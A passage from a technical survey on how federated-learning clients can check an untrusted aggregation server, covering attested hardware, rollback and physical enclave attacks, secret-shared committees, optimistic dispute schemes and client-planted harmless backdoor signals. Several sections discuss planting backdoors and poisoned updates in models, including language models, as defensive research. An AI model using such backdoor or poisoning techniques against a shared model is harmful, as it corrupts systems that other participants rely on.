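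These systems collect data over days, so a phone cannot wait for each program to start and then check it. Phones check one long-running program, a key service, which also runs in attested hardware. The phone encrypts its data with the service's key and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs allowed to read the data and how often they may do so. The key service checks the attestation of each program that requests the data and gives the decryption key only to programs on the list. Google can approve a new program, but it cannot use that program on data uploaded under an older policy that doesn't allow it.

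A second deployment, in Google's Recorder app, classifies transcripts of users' recordings by topic. A language model processes the transcripts inside the protected area, and only noisy totals leave it (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*).

The access policy for training Gboard's models contains the full text of the training program. Daly and colleagues compared the old and new systems on a Japanese language model. In the old system, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed over 38 days. The server never offered many of the others a task, and some were interrupted. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. With the new system, an English model trained in three weeks instead of two months and used a third of the privacy budget, with no significant change in typing speed or in how often users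 corrected its suggestions.

These uploads are training data, which in the original design never left the phone. Google has since redefined federated learning around the client's control over its data, so the data may leave the phone if only approved programs can read them. Privacy now depends much more on the hardware, because an attacker who broke into the protected area would find what people had typed, whereas one who broke into the old server would have found updates, or only their sum.

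### What an outsider can check

| Question about Google's systems | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Which programs may read the uploads? | Yes, from the log and the source code |
| Do the results carry enough noise? | Yes, by reading the program and the policy |
| How often may a program use the same data? | Yes, from the access policy |
| What does the operator's private code do to each user's data? | No, the operator can load it at run time |
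| Did every upload come from a real phone? | No |
| Did every upload reach the program? | No |
| Did the key service delete old keys on time? | No, the operator supplies the clock |

The published guarantees cover privacy but not poisoning. Daly and colleagues mention poisoning only when they describe OpenFL, an Intel system in which the clients' devices also run protected code.

Private code shows most clearly how different the two goals are. Google lets an analyst apply a secret function to each user's data before the public program clips, adds and noises the results. Eichner and colleagues point out that differential privacy holds whatever the function does, provided it handles one user at a time and keeps no state between users. A secret function could therefore turn D's data into zeros, or into examples that plant a backdoor, without breaking the privacy guarantee. For the same reason,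 Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, leave the exact clipping limits out of the access policy. An outsider can confirm that a limit exists, but not that it is low enough to restrain a dishonest client.

The published checks also end when the program releases the model to the operator. Daly and colleagues describe no step in which a phone confirms that the model it later installs is the one the program released. The signature in step 6 of the example would let the phone check this.

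To let clients check a poisoning defence, an operator could put the cosine filter and its threshold in the published program and allow no secret functions. Google's design would support this without new cryptography. The design already narrows the poisoning problem, because a phone that uploads text cannot send a crafted update like (−6, 4). It can only send false text, from which the program computes and clips an update.

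Attested hardware on clients' devices can also limit poisoning. In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a recorder in the device's protected area tracks each training step and signs a report, and the server excludes devices whose reports show tampering. The server no longer has to judge updates by how unusual they are, so honest clients with unusual data are not penalised. This approach still requires a trustworthy server. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) extends the check to the sensor that collected the data, on small embedded devices, but does not cover physical tampering.

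### Updates that never reach the program

The protected area has no network connection of its own, so everything it receives passes through the operator's ordinary software. That software can't read D's update, but it can identify it as D's and discard it. The program would then return (1.33, 1.33) with a valid attestation, because it ran correctly on everything it received.

Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious operator may control whose data go into which analysis, and can slow or halt the work. They require the system to protect users' privacy even then, but this doesn't ensure that a hospital's data are included. To enforce completeness, the program must read the finalised list of inputs from a bulletin board and withhold the result until it has every update on the list. It must also check that the list is current and complete, because the operator delivers the list and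 could pass on an old or shortened one.

The program could also send each client a signed receipt for the update it used. If D's receipt never arrived, D would know something had gone wrong but could not show whether the operator had discarded the update or the receipt.

The operator can add inputs as easily as it can remove them. Cheu and colleagues say their key service does not prevent invented uploads. Noise large enough to hide one person when every other client is fake still protects privacy, but it doesn't stop invented clients from outnumbering the honest ones in a filter. Cheu and colleagues are planning a rule that releases a result only if at least k devices contributed to it, but they warn that it will protect users only if the operator is honest, because fabricated uploads can count towards k.

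### Running a round twice

A program in a protected area loses its memory when the machine stops. To recover from a crash, it must save its state outside that area, encrypted so that only the same program can read it. The operator holds the saved files and can return an old one (a rollback) or start two copies of the program from the same file (forking). The program cannot detect from an old file alone that a newer one exists.

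Either trick lets the operator repeat a round. Suppose it runs the five-client round in full and gets (1.5, 1.5), the average of four accepted updates. It then restores the saved state, leaves out D and gets (1.33, 1.33), the average of three. The totals are (6, 6) and (4, 4), so D's update is the difference, (2, 2). Privacy noise helps only partly, because an operator that repeats each run 100 times and averages the results cuts the noise to a tenth. The operator could also repeat the round with different subsets of clients until it got a model it liked.

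*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) compares ways to prevent rollback. A program that never saves its state is safe from rollback but loses everything in a crash. A separate tamper-proof counter would reveal old files, but Intel has withdrawn the one built into SGX, and a program can't easily verify whether it is using the counter in its own machine or one the attacker controls elsewhere. The state can also be kept on several protected machines that update each other, though it may be lost if most of them fail at once. This approach also needs complicated code, and researchers have found flaws in some such systems.

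Google's key service runs on several machines and keeps the decryption keys and the record of past use together in protected memory. An operator that restarted every machine to erase the record would also erase the keys, making the uploads unreadable. Daly and colleagues give the example of a training program that releases a model every 10 rounds and saves its state after every round. If the program crashes in round 206, the key service lets it continue from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. The service does not allow an earlier state, because the program would then release the model for round 200 a second time with different noise.

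Takagi and Hasegawa instead have clients check the state. In each round, a random group of clients audits a proof that the server continued from the latest state, and the protected program completes the aggregation only if they approve. The chance of a forged proof getting through can be as low as 10⁻⁸. For example, if the operator controls a tenth of the clients and eight random auditors must all approve, the chance that it controls all eight is 0.1⁸, or 10⁻⁸. If the operator has invented nine tenths of the clients, the chance rises to 43%. This protection, like most others, therefore depends on who registers the clients.

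### Attacks on the hardware

Every check in this section relies on a signature from the chip maker's chain of certificates. A maker that colluded with the operator could certify a false report, so Cheu and colleagues assume that the two are independent. Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy fails only if the hardware is broken *and* somebody inside the operator exploits it. Requiring both failures is better than trusting the operator alone, but it protects clients least when the operator itself is dishonest, which is the case they worry about.

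Some attacks need only control of the host's software. The operator can observe which parts of memory a program uses, how long each step takes and how large the messages are, and these can reveal secrets. For example, if a filter skips the remaining work for rejected updates, its running time might reveal how many it rejected. Eichner and colleagues left defences against such side channels to later work.

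In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on server processors. All of them place a small device between the processor and its memory:

| Attack | Memory type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory accesses to read and change protected data |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Observes encrypted memory and works out recurring values |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, used in newer servers | Extends the WireTap approach to current Intel and AMD protection |

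SecurityWeek reported that the Battering RAM device costs about $50, and later that the one for TEE.fail costs under $1,000. The second report says TEE.fail also breaks attestation for Nvidia's protected graphics processors, which rely on the main processor's protection.

Intel acknowledges that attackers could use the first two methods against SGX's attestation keys. An operator who obtained such a key could sign a report that the approved filter was running while running other code on an unprotected machine and reading every update. D's check in step 4 would still succeed, so a leaked key would defeat both the correctness check and the privacy of the updates without clients noticing.

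Neither Intel nor AMD treats this as a flaw it must fix. In its announcement on TEE.fail (2025), Intel repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to a report of an attack that redirects memory, both give this reason for planning no mitigation. Intel also advised customers to protect their machines physically and pointed to an encryption feature in some processors that can add protection.

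That advice makes sense for a company that rents servers from a cloud provider and fears an intruder. In federated learning, the party that clients want to check may own the building that houses the server. A consortium could instead place the server with a hosting company that has no stake in the model. Clients would also have to accept reports only from that company's machines, because an attacker can extract a key from one machine and use it elsewhere. Van Overveldt and Ramage note that each chip has its own cryptographic identity, so the hosting company could publish a list of its chips.

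In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to keep finding side channels and cite two recent examples, SNPeek and TDXray. Google has so far responded by adding cryptography. In their system, which Google is using to evaluate Android's on-device safety features, phones encrypt their data so that the server can decrypt only the noisy total, with help from small committees of phones. The aggregation still runs in attested hardware, but the protected program never handles an unencrypted individual contribution, so a compromised chip would not expose one.

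This extra layer protects privacy but prevents the program from filtering individual updates. As under ordinary secure aggregation, a program that receives only the total cannot drop E's update. With this design, the operator can either have the hardware run any defence or keep individual updates private if the hardware fails, but not both.

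## Dividing or repeating the server's work among several parties

Other parties can repeat the server's calculation and compare results, or several servers can share the work so that no single server can read an update or change the result. Clients then depend on parties that are unlikely to collude, instead of on a chip maker or a long proof.

### Every client recomputes the result

The simplest check is for every client to receive every update and run the rule itself. Client D would download the five updates, compare each with its commitment on the bulletin board, run the cosine filter and get (1.5, 1.5). If the server had returned (1.33, 1.33), D would know that the server had left out D's update and could prove it to the others. This works for any public rule, including clustering rules such as FLAME, whose correct execution is hard to prove. Under FLTrust, the server would also have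 to publish its reference data.

Each client would have to download n × d numbers per round instead of d. With 50 clients and the 1,663,370-parameter image classifier, that is 333 MB per round instead of 6.7 MB, or 333 GB over 1,000 rounds. A phone in a round with 5,000 devices would have to download 33 GB. The calculation is light by comparison.

Every client could also try to reconstruct private data from the other clients' updates, and client E would learn whether its own update had passed the filter.

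A few institutions might still agree to share their updates and each repeat the server's calculation. Ten hospitals training the same classifier would each download about 67 MB per round, and a contract could forbid them to analyse each other's updates. Competing banks probably wouldn't agree to this. They could instead appoint an auditor to receive all the updates and repeat the calculation, but they would have to trust the auditor with their data.

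### Getting the same numbers on every machine

Recomputation works only if honest machines get exactly the same result. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, because it rounds to a limited number of digits after every step, so the order of additions can change the result. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) gives an example in which adding 10³⁰, −10³⁰ and 1 in that order gives 1, but adding the last two first gives 0, because 1 is too small to change −10³⁰. In simulations with Flower, a software framework for federated learning, the order varies because clients' replies arrive as the clients finish. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) had to add the replies in a fixed order to make repeated runs identical.

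Such differences usually affect only the last digits, but a filter can magnify them. If the threshold is extremely close to client B's similarity of 0.836, one machine may keep B and return (1.5, 1.5) while another drops B and returns (1.33, 1.67), and D could not tell this mismatch from cheating.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deterministic calculations, which give the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducible ones, which give the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware. Results can differ between processors because some round once when they multiply and add while others round twice, and some treat numbers very close to zero as zero. The paper's software fixes one convention for each of these cases and one order for every sum. It also computes each random number directly from a seed and a position, so clients who knew the seed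 could use the same method to regenerate a server's privacy noise. These measures slow computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier version of the software slowed a language model with about a billion parameters by around 60%.

Aggregation is much simpler than training. If clients round their updates to whole numbers, as they already do for secure aggregation, sums and products give the same result in any order. The aggregation rule then only has to specify how to round after divisions and square roots.

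### Splitting updates between servers

Clients can hide their updates from every server by splitting them into secret shares. With two servers, D could send the random mask from the secure aggregation example, (40, 75), to one server and its masked update, (62, 27), to the other. Each server adds the shares from all the clients, and the two totals add up to (0, 10). Filtering takes more work because the servers must exchange messages whenever they multiply or compare hidden numbers.

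Protocols differ in how many servers have to be honest. If a protocol with ten servers requires only one to be honest, the updates stay private even if the other nine collude, and the honest server can detect a wrong step and refuse to continue. But it can't make the others finish, so any single server can stop a round. If the protocol requires an honest majority, five colluding servers can break its guarantees, but an honest majority can finish a round without the others, and a client can accept the answer that most servers give.

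### A committee of clients

Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning*, removed the central server altogether. They had competing banks in mind, each of which might break the protocol if that served its interests. In their design, the clients take turns doing the server's work:

1. Every client commits to some random bits and then reveals them. The combined bits select a committee, and the choice is random as long as at least one client is honest.
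2. Each client trains and sends one secret share of its update to every committee member.
3. The committee checks that each hidden update has a permitted form.
4. The committee runs the aggregation rule on the shares, reconstructs only the result and sends it to all the clients.
5. Each client accepts the result that most committee members sent.

Calculations on shares are slow, so the clients do as much as possible beforehand. If the rule limits every parameter to between −3 and 3, E should cut its update from (−6, 4) to (−3, 3) before sharing it. The committee checks only that E's values lie within the limits, not that E cut its update correctly, because any values within the limits could have come from an honest client.

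The committee must be large enough that a random draw almost never produces a dishonest majority. Franzese and colleagues use 46 members for simple rules, which keeps the chance of a dishonest majority below one in a trillion if a tenth of the clients are dishonest. Their version of FLTrust needs 121 members because it multiplies hidden numbers, which requires two thirds of the members to be honest. If the committee must also tolerate a tenth of its honest members dropping out, the two sizes rise to 60 and 218.

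Phones can also form committees. *Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator* (2023) draws committees of 45 devices. If 3% of all devices are malicious, the chance that a committee has more than 18 malicious members is below 10⁻¹³. But if half of all clients are fake, a committee of 46 has a dishonest majority 44% of the time.

With 1,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, a rule in which each client sends one bit per parameter took the committee about 46 seconds of processor time per round. Centered clipping, which limits each value as in the example above, took about 30 times as long per round but needed far fewer rounds.

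The clients in this system don't check the result themselves. They rely on the draw having produced an honest majority, and a dishonest majority could send everyone the same false model.

### PRoVEFL: filtering masked updates

In July 2026, Kasyap and colleagues published PRoVEFL, which needs two or more servers but only one honest one. It supports Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust. The servers work on encrypted updates and decrypt only values that a secret random number has scaled. With two servers, a round goes as follows:

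1. Each server picks a secret random number and publishes it in encrypted form. Adding the encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their total, r, which neither server knows.
2. Each client multiplies its update by r under encryption. It sends the first half of the parameters to one server and the second half to the other. It also publishes a commitment to every parameter.
3. The servers compute the values that the rule needs, such as distances, on the encrypted data. They decrypt these together, since decryption needs every server.
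4. Each server publishes a proof of its results, and the other server checks it against the clients' commitments. If a check fails, the honest server withholds its part of the decryption and the round stops.
5. The servers use the scaled values to decide which updates count.

If r is 7, the servers running Krum see every squared distance multiplied by 49. The scores are 98 for A, B, C and D and 5,439 for E, so the ranking doesn't change. For the trimmed mean, the servers see scaled differences between the clients' values and can sort the values by the signs of those differences. For FLTrust, they see the scaled products of each client's update with the reference update.

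A client that colludes with a server could find r by dividing a scaled value by its own original value. Kasyap and colleagues therefore add to each scaled value a random number small enough to leave the order intact. The published equations for the check in step 4 don't include this number, so it is unclear how the check would work on the altered values.

The commitments are a bigger problem because, like the hashes in the original VeriFL, they have no random part, and each one covers a single parameter. If clients round their parameters to 16 bits, each parameter has only 65,536 possible values. Anyone could compute the commitment to every value, match the results against the public record, and recover every client's update. Commitments with random openings would fix this, but the servers' check would also have to change.

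### Who does the checking, and at what cost

Kasyap and colleagues write that their mechanism lets clients verify the servers, but in the protocol the two servers check each other, and clients only publish commitments. If the servers collude, nobody checks their work. The proof of integrity also covers only intermediate values, such as the scaled distances, and not the final model that a server sends to clients. A client that received different models from the two servers would know that something was wrong, but not which server to trust.

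The reported computing time and data sent depend heavily on the rule. A client needed 0.18 seconds and sent about 10 MB for a model with 100,000 parameters, and needed 0.73 seconds and sent 20 MB for one with 500,000. With 100,000 parameters, a server applying a simple limit to each parameter needed 1.5 seconds for 100 clients and 2.9 seconds for 200. Rules that compare clients with each other took far longer. The encrypted work for the trimmed mean rose from 14 seconds with 50 clients to 161 seconds with 100, and Krum took more than 100 seconds with 100 clients. The table shows the data sent per round with two servers and 100,000 parameters.

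| Rule | 50 clients | 100 clients | 200 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 0.13 GB | 0.26 GB | 0.53 GB |
| Trimmed mean | 0.82 GB | 2.26 GB | 5.92 GB |
| Krum | 3.22 GB | 13.03 GB | 26.18 GB |

Kasyap and colleagues' breakdown of running times omits verification, which could well take longer than everything else. For Krum, they count one pairing, a slow elliptic-curve operation, per parameter regardless of the number of clients, but their protocol has each server check every pair of clients. With 100 clients there are 4,950 pairs, so each server would need about 250 million pairings per round. At a millisecond each, these would take 37 minutes even if spread perfectly over the 112 logical processors of their test machine.

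In Zhou's two-server scheme, the clients check the sum with their own tags, but the scheme can't filter updates. Before training starts, each server sends the clients a random seed, and the clients generate the initial model from both seeds, so neither server can plant a backdoor in that model as long as the two don't coordinate.

### Repeating the calculation on a ledger

The nodes of a blockchain all run the same program, called a smart contract, on the same inputs, and they accept a result only if enough of them agree. If the contract contained the aggregation rule, clients could rely on the network instead of one server. *Voltran*, by Wang and colleagues, argues against this because every node would have to repeat the whole calculation, which is far too slow and costly for large models, and because everyone could see the updates. An early system called BAFFLE used contracts as the aggregator,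 and *Decentralized Federated Learning Based on Committees and Blockchain* (2022) criticises it as inefficient. In its own design, a committee agrees on the result first, and the contract is used only to accept it and hand out rewards and penalties.

*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* proposes a committee of seven nodes and estimates a cost of about $2 to $5 per round for 10,000 contributors. Nearly all of this is for running the committee, and the ledger accounts for less than three cents.

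Many projects that combine federated learning with a blockchain record results without recomputing them. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a system that stores only a short digest of each contribution, so its fees don't depend on the size of the model. The digests can give clients a record of who submitted what, but they don't show that anyone filtered the updates correctly. *FWeb3* (2026) states that if the project's owner runs the aggregation, clients have to assume that the owner is honest, even if the payments and registrations are on a blockchain.

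### Settling a disagreement cheaply

If two parties repeat a calculation and disagree, someone has to find out which is right. Arun and colleagues use refereed delegation, in which several providers run the same program and a referee with little computing power, possibly the client itself, settles any dispute. The referee accepts the correct result if at least one provider is honest.

Suppose two servers run the cosine filter on the same updates, and the first returns (1.5, 1.5) while the second returns (1.33, 1.33). Each publishes hashes of its intermediate results: the scaled updates, the reference direction, the similarities, the list of accepted clients and the average. The hashes first differ at the list of accepted clients, because the second server has left out D. The referee only has to compare D's similarity, 0.967, with the threshold, 0.5, to see that the second server is wrong.

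If the disputed step is long, the referee can keep halving it. The two servers compare their running totals halfway through, then halfway through the part where they first differ, and so on. For a sum over 1,663,370 parameters, 21 halvings are enough to find the single addition on which they disagree.

The servers do all the work at least twice, but Arun and colleagues put the total overhead for machine-learning programs at less than a factor of ten, compared with at least 10,000 for cryptographic proofs. But if all the servers return the same wrong result, no dispute arises and the client accepts it. Each server must also be able to read every update.

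### Results that stand until someone objects

In an optimistic scheme, only one party has to do the calculation. It posts the result with a deposit, and the result stands unless a challenger shows an error within a set time. A blockchain or another referee settles any dispute. *Game of Coding* (2026) explains that the referee only has to recompute the first step on which the two sides differ. Blockchains use this method in optimistic rollups, which process transactions off the main chain and post the outcome to it.

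A federated server could post its result and the hashes of its intermediate steps on the bulletin board, and any client could object, but clients could rely on this only under several conditions.

A challenger needs all the updates to find an error, so at least one party besides the server must be able to read them. Recomputation's privacy problem therefore remains, although only the challengers have to see the updates.

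**Each step must be reproducible.** Otherwise an honest server could lose its deposit because of a rounding difference.

Somebody must check the server's work, but checking takes effort and earns nothing if the server never cheats. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, calls this the verifier's dilemma and argues that it could undermine the security of existing rollups. According to *opML* (2024), a rational validator never checks if the probability of cheating is below the cost of a check divided by what the validator has at stake. If a check costs $1 and $1,000 is at stake, a server could cheat in slightly fewer than one round in 1,000 without giving anyone a financial reason to check. A hospital that will use the model on its patients has other reasons to check, but a phone owner has few.

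**The objection must get through.** *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) requires an honest watcher at all times and a main chain that doesn't suppress challenges. If the server controls the board, it can delete D's objection.

Clients also have to wait for a challenge period to end in each round. If it lasts one hour, 1,000 rounds would take about 42 days or more. Clients could keep training in the meantime, but they would run the same risk as when they check sums in batches.

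Clients can share the checking. Donaghy and colleagues propose this for auditing the training of a language model, with many volunteers each replaying a few steps. In a round with 50 clients, each could secretly decide at random, after the server has posted its result, whether to download the updates and check them. If each checks one round in ten on average, the chance that nobody checks a given round is 0.5%, or 7% if only 25 of the clients are honest. This would cut the average download to a tenth of what full recomputation needs.

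### Schemes that check the clients instead

Some optimistic schemes check the clients' training instead of the server. In *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), each client commits to its training data and its update and puts down a deposit. A committee replays randomly chosen training steps on secret-shared data, and a client that fails loses its deposit. The replay never exactly matches the result from the client's own processor, so the committee accepts differences up to a limit measured beforehand on honest runs.

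In a test with five clients, auditing 1% of the steps was almost 99 times as fast as replaying all of them. At that rate, a client that cheats once has a 1% chance of being caught, and one that cheats 100 times has a 63% chance. Su and colleagues say a client that trains honestly on poisoned data will pass. They also leave the aggregation to an existing protocol, so this check wouldn't help D if the server dropped its update.

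### Can clients check that the servers are independent?

Clients can't detect collusion from the messages they receive, because two servers that secretly pool their shares can send exactly what honest ones would. Clients therefore have to rely on the servers being run by independent parties. Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, point out that renting machines from different cloud providers doesn't help if one developer controls them all.

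Independent organisations can run the separate servers, but this is slow to arrange. For Firefox's usage statistics, Mozilla runs one server and the ISRG, the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt web certificates, runs the other. Meta reported that it initially took months to bring a new advertiser into a system of this kind. *Flock* (Kaviani, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes finding such outside parties as the main obstacle to these systems.

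Dauterman and colleagues suggest letting users audit the servers instead. Attestation and an append-only log, much as in Google's system, let clients confirm that all the servers run the same published code. The servers preferably use chips from different makers, so that an attacker would have to break several kinds of chip. As with Google's log, the published code could still be harmful, and the audit offers only limited protection against a malicious developer who can push updates.

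Institutions can do better by running a server themselves. If a protocol needs only one honest server, a hospital that operates one knows that the condition holds. Kasyap and colleagues tested PRoVEFL with up to ten servers, so ten hospitals could each run one and check the others' work, if the commitments were repaired and the checks also covered the final model. Any one of them could then halt training, but none would have to trust the others to get a correct result.

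## Testing the server with planted signals

A hospital that cannot run a server or recompute every round can still test the server. It trains a deliberate quirk into its update and checks whether the returned model has it. In March 2026, Qin and colleagues published such a protocol for consortia that hire an outside company to run the server. They worry that the company, which has no stake in the model, might leave out updates to save work or to favour one member.

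The quirk is a harmless backdoor. Before training starts, each client secretly chooses a trigger, such as a red square of 2 × 2 pixels in a certain position, and a label to go with it. Each client also receives a secret number that decides in which rounds it is the tester. If client D is the tester, the round goes as follows:

1. D trains on its own data and gets its ordinary update.
2. D stamps the red square on a set of images a tenth the size of its training data and labels them all "bird". It then computes the change that would teach the model to call these images birds.
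3. D multiplies this change by ten, adds it to its update and sends the result.
4. The server returns the new model, and D runs the stamped images through it. If the model calls at least 70% of them birds, D accepts the round.

In the five-client example, suppose the change for the trigger is (0.5, −0.5). D multiplies it by ten and adds it to its update, which goes from (2, 2) to (7, −3). The server divides by five, so the plain average moves from (0, 2) to (1, 1), a shift of (1, −1), or twice the original change. With 100 clients, D would have to multiply by 200 to get the same shift, so the method suits small consortia much better than networks of phones.

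### Why the signal must fade

If a signal lasted, D might still see a response from its previous test after the server had dropped its new update, and old signals would interfere with new ones. *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* (Luo and Chow, 2024) reports experiments on four image datasets in which many clients planted triggers at once. The models gave the planted response to at least 96% of trigger images on average. When some pairs of clients used the same trigger with different labels, the average fell to between 49% and 68%, too low to pass a 70% threshold even with an honest server.

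Qin and colleagues avoid collisions within a round by having only one tester. Between rounds they rely on catastrophic forgetting, neural networks' tendency to lose what they no longer train on. When they trained one client's model only on clean data, its response to the triggers never rose above 70%. After the last round, each institution trains the model a little more on its own clean data and keeps the result, which removes what is left of the signals.

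### Why the server must not know the tester

A server that knew D was testing could include D's update and drop anyone else's. It could easily recognise the tester by reading the updates, because (7, −3) has a length of 7.62 and no other honest update in the example is longer than 2.24. The protocol therefore runs under secure aggregation.

The schedule is a weaker point. Each of the n clients gets a different number from 0 to n − 1 and tests in the rounds whose number leaves that remainder when divided by n, so the order repeats every n rounds. The tester also broadcasts its verdict. If the broadcast reveals who sent it, a server with five clients knows the whole schedule after five rounds and can then drop any client except the tester without risk of detection. Clients could hide the tester by all sending a verdict every round, with the non-testers always accepting.

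A client that colludes with the server can tell the server its number. If E does so, the server can identify the one round in five when no other client is testing, and drop any honest client in that round.

### The chance of catching an omission

Suppose the server leaves out a share ρ of the clients, chosen at random each time, in k rounds. The tester is among them with probability ρ, so each round passes unnoticed with probability 1 − ρ. The chance that at least one tester notices is

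$$P = 1 - (1-\rho)^k .$$

| Rounds with omissions | ρ = 0.1 (1 client in 10) | ρ = 0.02 (1 client in 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 64% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 87% |

The formula treats the rounds as independent, so it underestimates the chance of catching a server that always drops the same client. With ten clients, D's turn comes once every ten rounds, so a server that always leaves D out is certain to fail D's test within ten rounds, while the formula gives only a 65% chance.

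When the server drops one client in ten, a planted signal misses a single omission nine times out of ten. A sum check would normally catch the missing update in the same round. It would also catch a server that adds up all the updates correctly and then adds its own backdoor. The planted signal would probably miss this, because D's trigger would still work.

### Results and running times

Qin and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and two sets of colour photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with 100. With an honest server, the response stayed above 70%, whether the clients' data were evenly or unevenly distributed. When the server left out the tester's update every tenth round, the response fell in those rounds to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. With a gap this wide, ordinary variation should rarely cause a wrong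 verdict under plain averaging. After the final clean training, accuracy was close to that of ordinary federated learning.

The method also needs very little computation, because the tester only does some extra training and runs the model on its stamped images. The table compares its time per round in seconds with that of two cryptographic sum checks, LightVeriFL and a two-server scheme by Yang and others.

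| Model and dataset | Planted signal | LightVeriFL | Yang and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.39 | 38.56 | 274.32 |
| MobileNet-V1, SVHN | 0.67 | 517.39 | 1,800.76 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.03 | 1,934.16 | did not finish |

On ResNet-18 the planted signal was almost 1,900 times as fast as LightVeriFL, but newer sum checks are also much faster than LightVeriFL. If EIFL's time grows in proportion to the model's size, its check would take under 20 seconds for ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. That is still slower than the planted signal, which takes one second on a graphics card, but it lets every client check the sum in every round.

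### Only the tester is convinced

If the response falls to 10%, D knows that something happened to its update but cannot prove it to the other clients. D could publish its stamped images and show that the model doesn't respond to them, but the same would be true if D had never planted a signal. Secure aggregation hides what D sent, so the other clients cannot tell whether D was cheated or wants to stop the training.

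To settle the question, D would need a signed commitment to its update on a shared record, and would have to open it. Opening it would reveal the update, and the clients would be using the cryptography that the planted signal was meant to replace.

### An honest filter can fail the test

Poisoning filters are designed to remove updates like a tester's, which are unusually long and deliberately push the model towards a wrong answer. Suppose an honest server in the five-client example runs the cosine filter with a threshold of 0.5. D's amplified update, (7, −3), has a similarity of 0.36, so the server drops it along with E's and returns (1.33, 1.33). D sees no response to its planted signal and wrongly concludes that the server cheated.

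Qin and colleagues tested their protocol only with plain averaging, so its behaviour under a filter is an inference from experiments with related signals. The closest evidence comes from *FedIPR* (2021), in which clients plant triggers throughout training so that they can later prove they helped to train a stolen model. With ten clients and CIFAR-10, the share of triggers that worked depended on the aggregation rule:

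| Rule | Triggers that worked |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.82% |
| Multi-Krum | 79.82% |
| Bulyan, which combines Krum-style selection with trimming | 68.67% |
| Trimmed mean | 63.25% |

These rates are high enough to prove ownership, since guessing would give about 10%. But under a 70% threshold, honest servers running Bulyan or the trimmed mean would have failed the test. A client testing alone would probably get lower rates, because every client in *FedIPR* had triggers, so none stood out for having them.

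Luo and Chow had an honest server remove backdoors from each client's model before averaging, without trying to distinguish harmless backdoors from harmful ones. On CIFAR-10, the response to triggers on ordinary images fell from 97% to 12%. A tester could hardly tell this 12% from the 10% that Qin and colleagues measured when the server left the tester out.

The newest experiment uses language models. In *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026) had two of 30 clients train on text with a hidden statistical pattern, then looked for it in the finished model. Under plain averaging, they easily found three of the four kinds of pattern they tried. Under RandEigen, a rule that repeatedly removes the most deviant updates, they found no significant trace in any of the 18 combinations of pattern, model and dataset. They note that most existing watermarks closely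 resemble poisoned updates. The server in their study uses RandEigen to remove the patterns, but an honest server running it to defend against poisoning would remove them too.

The patterns survived two other robust rules, but those defences were weak here. Huang and colleagues say the rules cannot reach their theoretical strength on models of this size. It's hard to see how a consortium could make an exception for testers, because a filter that lets D's trigger through would probably also let through a harmful trigger from E.

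Length limits create the same conflict, and they can operate even under secure aggregation. A limit of 3 would shrink D's update from (7, −3) to (2.76, −1.18), so the signal would reach the average at about 40% of its intended strength. D could not compensate by amplifying more, because the limit would shrink a longer update to the same length.

The method therefore works best when the server computes a plain average under secure aggregation without filtering. Sum checks already work in that setting, so the planted signal mainly saves computation.

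### Other ways for clients to check

In *VeriFi*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) use the same kind of measurement to let a departing client check whether the model has forgotten its data. The client announces its departure, marks its data, and watches the model's response to the marked data over the next few rounds. They warn that using a backdoor as the marker puts every participant at risk, since all of them use the same model. They propose instead using examples from the client's own data to which the model is especially sensitive.

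An inclusion test could presumably use such examples too, and a filter would be less likely to reject the update. But the signal would be fainter, and Gao, Ma and colleagues note that a model's accuracy may hardly change when a single participant leaves.

*FedIPR* also tests a second signal, a secret string of bits that a client trains into the signs of certain parameters. Under the same three robust rules, clients could still read at least 97.5% of their bits correctly. The strings became readable within about 30 rounds of training. Clients that had done no training read only about half their bits correctly, as they would by guessing. A string like this could show that a client's updates have affected the model over a long period, but probably not whether the server used the update from a particular round.

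A signature convinces an outsider more easily than any of these signals. In *FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025), the clients jointly sign the finished model, which works only if enough of them take part. They also create a shared secret. A client can later show a third party the signature and prove that it knows the secret, without revealing which client it is. The protocol adds 0.97 seconds per round, and the later proof takes 0.06 seconds.

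But FedPoP assumes a server that follows the protocol, and the signature shows only that the client belonged to the group. If a dishonest server left D's update out of the sum but passed on D's other messages, D would probably still get a valid proof of participation.
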